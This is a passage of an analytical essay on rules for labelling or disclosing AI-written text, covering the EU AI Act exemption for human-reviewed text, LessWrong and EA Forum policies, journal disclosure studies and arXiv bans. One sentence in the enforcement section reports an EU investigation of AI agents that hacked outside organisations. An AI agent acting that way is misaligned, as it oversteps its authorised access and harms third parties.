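Editorial responsibility can lie with an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company, as long as they hold the ultimate legal responsibility for publication. Readers must be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily. The Commission accepts these details in a website's terms and conditions, but it doesn't accept a label there, because people often don't read the terms. A reader may therefore have to search the terms to find out who is responsible for an unlabelled article.

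The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) asks signatories to put a label containing the letters "AI" in a clear place, such as the top of the text. Established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption. Other signatories must have a policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. The European Commission (2026) reports that 219 organisations, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, had signed the part of the code that covers labelling by 18 November.

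Signatories don't have to keep a record of each review. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but could make it hard to establish later whether anybody examined a particular article. An authority might have to infer the answer from the number of editors and articles.

One passage of the code could also mislead publishers. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the text that needs a label as text that no human has reviewed and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Taken literally, this would let a company leave unread articles unlabelled just by accepting responsibility for them. The Commission's guidelines rule that out, because the exemption requires both review and responsibility.

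Even with the guidelines, publishers can't be sure how much control is enough. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls the threshold vague. It cites the media scholar Krisztina Rozgonyi, who thinks regular professional editing meets the threshold, but that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

### Penalties and enforcement

A publisher that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A website with a turnover of €200,000 can therefore be fined at most €6,000, which may be less than it would cost to have someone check hundreds of articles. The owner could avoid both the fine and the expense of checking by labelling the articles.

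Anyone can complain to the national authorities about a missing label, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that enforcement depends partly on whether member states designate those authorities properly and give them enough resources. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, but this first test of the Act's enforcement is unlikely to settle how carefully an editor has to read machine-generated text.

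### An editor who remains undecided

The exemption requires someone to review the text and someone to take responsibility for it, but it doesn't require anyone to believe it. Suppose an article written by a model for the island's newspaper states that the loss of the nine o'clock ferry has driven away a fifth of the winter visitors. The editor confirms from the tourist office's figures that visitor numbers fell by a fifth, and that the article correctly quotes the hoteliers who blame the ferry. But the winter was unusually stormy, and she can't decide whether the loss of the ferry or the weather kept people away. She publishes the article unchanged, and the newspaper accepts responsibility for it.

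She appears to meet both conditions. She has examined the substance, checked the facts and sources, and could have rejected the article, so it needs no label. But she doesn't believe its main claim. She doesn't think it is false either, so she keeps Grice's first submaxim, taken literally, but she breaks the second because she lacks adequate evidence that the ferry was the cause.

An authority might object that the editor hasn't finished checking the facts while the main one is in doubt. The Commission's guidelines require her to check the article's accuracy but don't specify what to do when the check is inconclusive. A careful editor would change the sentence to "Hoteliers blame the loss of the nine o'clock ferry for the fall in visitors", which she does believe. In that case her professional standards, rather than the exemption, would ensure that she believes what she publishes.

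How often this matters depends on the subject. Someone who looks up a departure time in the current timetable will almost always end up believing it, but a person may conscientiously review a forecast, an opinion or a claim about causes and still have no view.

Newspapers have long published opinion pieces that their editors doubt or reject. The columnist believes the opinion, and the editor is responsible for printing it. If a model writes the column, the editor can do the same job, but perhaps nobody holds the opinion. The exemption relies on an editorial role that developed around human authors.

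Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave belief out of the law. An authority can ask an editor for her notes and sources, but it can't inspect what she believed on the day of publication. For the visitor who wants a departure time, an editor who has checked the timetable is also more useful than one who sincerely trusts her memory.

The exemption also limits what readers can learn from labels. Under this rule, a label usually means that nobody reviewed the text or that nobody holds editorial responsibility for it, so readers who take labels as a sign of missing human supervision would often be right. Readers can learn much less from the absence of a label, because a person may have written the text, an editor may have reviewed a model's draft, the text may be outside the rule, or the publisher may be ignoring the law.

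### Marked blocks on LessWrong

LessWrong adopted a stricter rule in March 2026 because its moderators wanted readers to be able to take a post as its author's testimony. Members must put model output in a visually distinct block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is exempt, and the moderators told Neel Nanda that this could include tidying up dictation.

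The forum's previous guideline focused more on checking. Members who used a model to help them write were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they hadn't verified. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban. The moderators admit that they enforced it mostly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on established ones. Now a detector automatically rejects posts from both groups that score above a threshold.

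The moderator who announced the policy compared unmarked model output to plagiarism. Plagiarists take credit for other people's work and misinform readers about what they themselves believe. By this argument, the rule makes sense even if models have minds, because the words would still be someone else's.

Another moderator would have preferred the blocks to look more like quotations. That would suit the purpose of the rule, since people who quote a sentence show it to their readers without claiming it is true. The forum chose a different typeface, which confused one early viewer, who thought that only the paragraph with the model's name was generated.

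It is also unclear when a revision becomes substantial. The moderators' explanation is "We'll know it when we see it." Members who pass a draft back and forth with a model can't easily divide the result into human and machine blocks, and one commenter said good writing produced this way almost never has such clear divisions.

The rule does more to ensure that members believe what they post than that they have evidence for it. Suppose a member asks a model when the last ferry leaves, believes the answer and reports it in his own words. His post needs no block, because the policy exempts facts that people find with a model's help as long as they do the writing themselves. But his only evidence is the model's answer.

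### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

In May 2026 the EA Forum began requiring authors to disclose AI use at the top of their posts. Its moderators wanted a compromise between banning generated text and leaving its quality to readers' votes. They dropped the requirement on 3 July. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) explains that some authors added statements when they had used AI only for research or not at all, while others understated their use by claiming to have substantially edited posts that were plainly low-effort.

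The moderators had already been using the Pangram detector to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and had found it remarkably accurate. The forum now scans every post and may label it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can dispute their labels.

An author's disclosure is an assertion, so readers must presume it is sincere. The forum found that it couldn't rely on this and switched to a detector, whose reading an author can't change by lying. But the label concerns only the wording, not whether the author checked the post or stands by it. Authors can still choose to describe how they used AI.

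In the comments on the policy, one member compared disclosure to the list of ingredients on a food packet and said that people have a right to know whom they are interacting with. Another suggested a possible reply, that shoppers can't see what is in their food, whereas readers can see all the words and judge them. That reply is good for an argument that readers can assess for themselves. It is less convincing for a statistic or a departure time, because neither the words nor the label shows where the author got it.

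A third member objected that the forum was using the wrong criterion. One person can restate a model's mistaken research in their own words, while another checks the research and works through many drafts with a model to express it clearly. An accurate detector would label only the second post, though the first is more likely to mislead.

Authors can also see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This helps honest authors spot a false alarm, but others could reword a post until the label disappears. Even honest authors might change how they write. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a warning about a "style tax", in which researchers simplify their grammar and flatten their prose so that detectors won't flag it.

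### Journals that ask authors to disclose

Academic journals have tried disclosure on a much larger scale. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI use in January 2025. Almost all of these policies let authors use AI but required them to declare it. Only 27 journals banned AI use.

He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but they estimated that about 17% of papers from those three months showed statistical signs of AI use, about 40 times the share that disclosed it.

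The ratio is only approximate. He and Bu estimated the share of AI content, which isn't the same as the share of papers that contain some. If many papers have a little AI text each, the gap is wider than 40 to one. But their method can't distinguish a sentence polished by AI from one generated by it, and some journals don't require authors to disclose light editing. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed statements that some journals ask for just before the references.

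Authors seem more likely to disclose when a publisher asks for a specific statement. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched engineering articles for disclosures anywhere outside the reference list and found them in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Most came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier study, which covered a different field.

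A general policy may have much less effect. He and Bu report that two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of all the journals had one, disclosure seems to have been no more common in those journals, though some policies may have been too new to make a difference. AI use also grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. He and Bu count this as a failure, but rules that allow AI use if authors declare it would not necessarily reduce it.

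Authors may have several reasons not to disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasises the worry that admitting it will harm an author's reputation. Authors may also be unsure what they have to disclose. Bradford reports that a critic named Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that computer scientists thought it more important to disclose AI use in designing and analysing research than in writing, and less important the more a person was involved. The disclosures in papers didn't match these expectations. Yet AI use in the analysis has more bearing than AI use in the writing on whether the authors have adequate evidence for their claims.

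Detectors don't make up for missing disclosures, because they often flag different papers from the ones that disclose AI use. In March 2025, a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, according to *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026). Few authors had disclosed AI use, though the journal requires disclosure. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers that did disclose it. It may have missed some generated text, or the authors may have used too little AI to reach the detector's 10% threshold.

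### Being able to defend a claim

Even full disclosure wouldn't establish that an author understands the paper. Mirończuk argues that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the work. A statement such as "I used model X to suggest citations" doesn't show whether the author read the sources or can explain why they support the claim.

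Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as having a model correct the language, from cognitive delegation, in which the model's output shapes what the paper claims or how it supports those claims. The same task, such as listing possible references, can be either. It is routine if the author assesses each source and doesn't treat the list as complete, but cognitive if the author relies on the list to decide which sources count. Cognitive delegation can also be acceptable, but the author then has to evaluate the result appropriately, for instance by testing it or comparing it with alternatives.

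This standard is closer than a disclosure to what readers want from a speaker, but someone can meet it without belief. The undecided editor could set out the case for blaming the ferry as well as any hotelier. She would need much stronger evidence to justify the claim, and most people who had such evidence would believe it. But Stella, who teaches evolution well without believing in it, can understand, justify and defend her lesson. Mirończuk doesn't propose that authors report their warrant, so a reader would have to test it by asking questions.

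Publishers can instead punish authors when a paper shows visible signs that nobody checked it. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that the research repository arXiv now bans scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content. arXiv's chairman says authors have "full responsibility" for work published in their name. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the paper, because an author who had looked for the source would have found that it didn't exist. False claims that cite real sources are harder to catch.

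### What each rule secures

The table shows what a reader can count on if everyone follows the rule.

| Rule | Origin of the wording | Review | A party to blame | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule, labelled text | Yes | No | Not necessarily a named one | No |
| EU rule, exempt text | No, because it needs no label | Yes, including a check of the facts | Yes, with contact details | No |
| LessWrong, unmarked text | Yes, apart from light editing | No | The member who posted it | Not required, but the rule is meant to protect it |
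| LessWrong, marked block | Yes, with the model's name | No | The member who posted it | No |
| EA Forum, disclosure by authors (May 2026) | Yes | Only if the author describes it | The author | No |
| EA Forum, automatic labels (July 2026) | Roughly, if the detector is right | No | The author | No |
| Journals' disclosure rules | Partly, because some exempt light editing | Not by the disclosure itself | The authors | No |
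| arXiv's one-year ban | No | Indirectly, by punishing signs that it is missing | The authors | No |
| Mirończuk's standard | No | Yes, where a model shaped the claims | An author who can defend the claim | Not strictly |

A rule could require publishers to declare that someone believes every claim on the page. But an owner who publishes pages unread could make that declaration as easily as an honest editor. An authority's best check would be to ask whether anyone had reviewed the page, which is already the test under the EU rule.

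Publishers could tell readers more than these rules require. The ferry guide could include a note that a model wrote it and a named editor checked the times against the ferry company's timetable on 3 December. The visitor would then know where the wording came from, what had been checked and whom to ask. The note would also be an ordinary assertion, because the editor knows whether she checked the times and would be lying if she hadn't. But publishers have little incentive to mention the model, because the EU rule requires no label on an article that an editor has properly reviewed, and readers tend to trust labelled text less.
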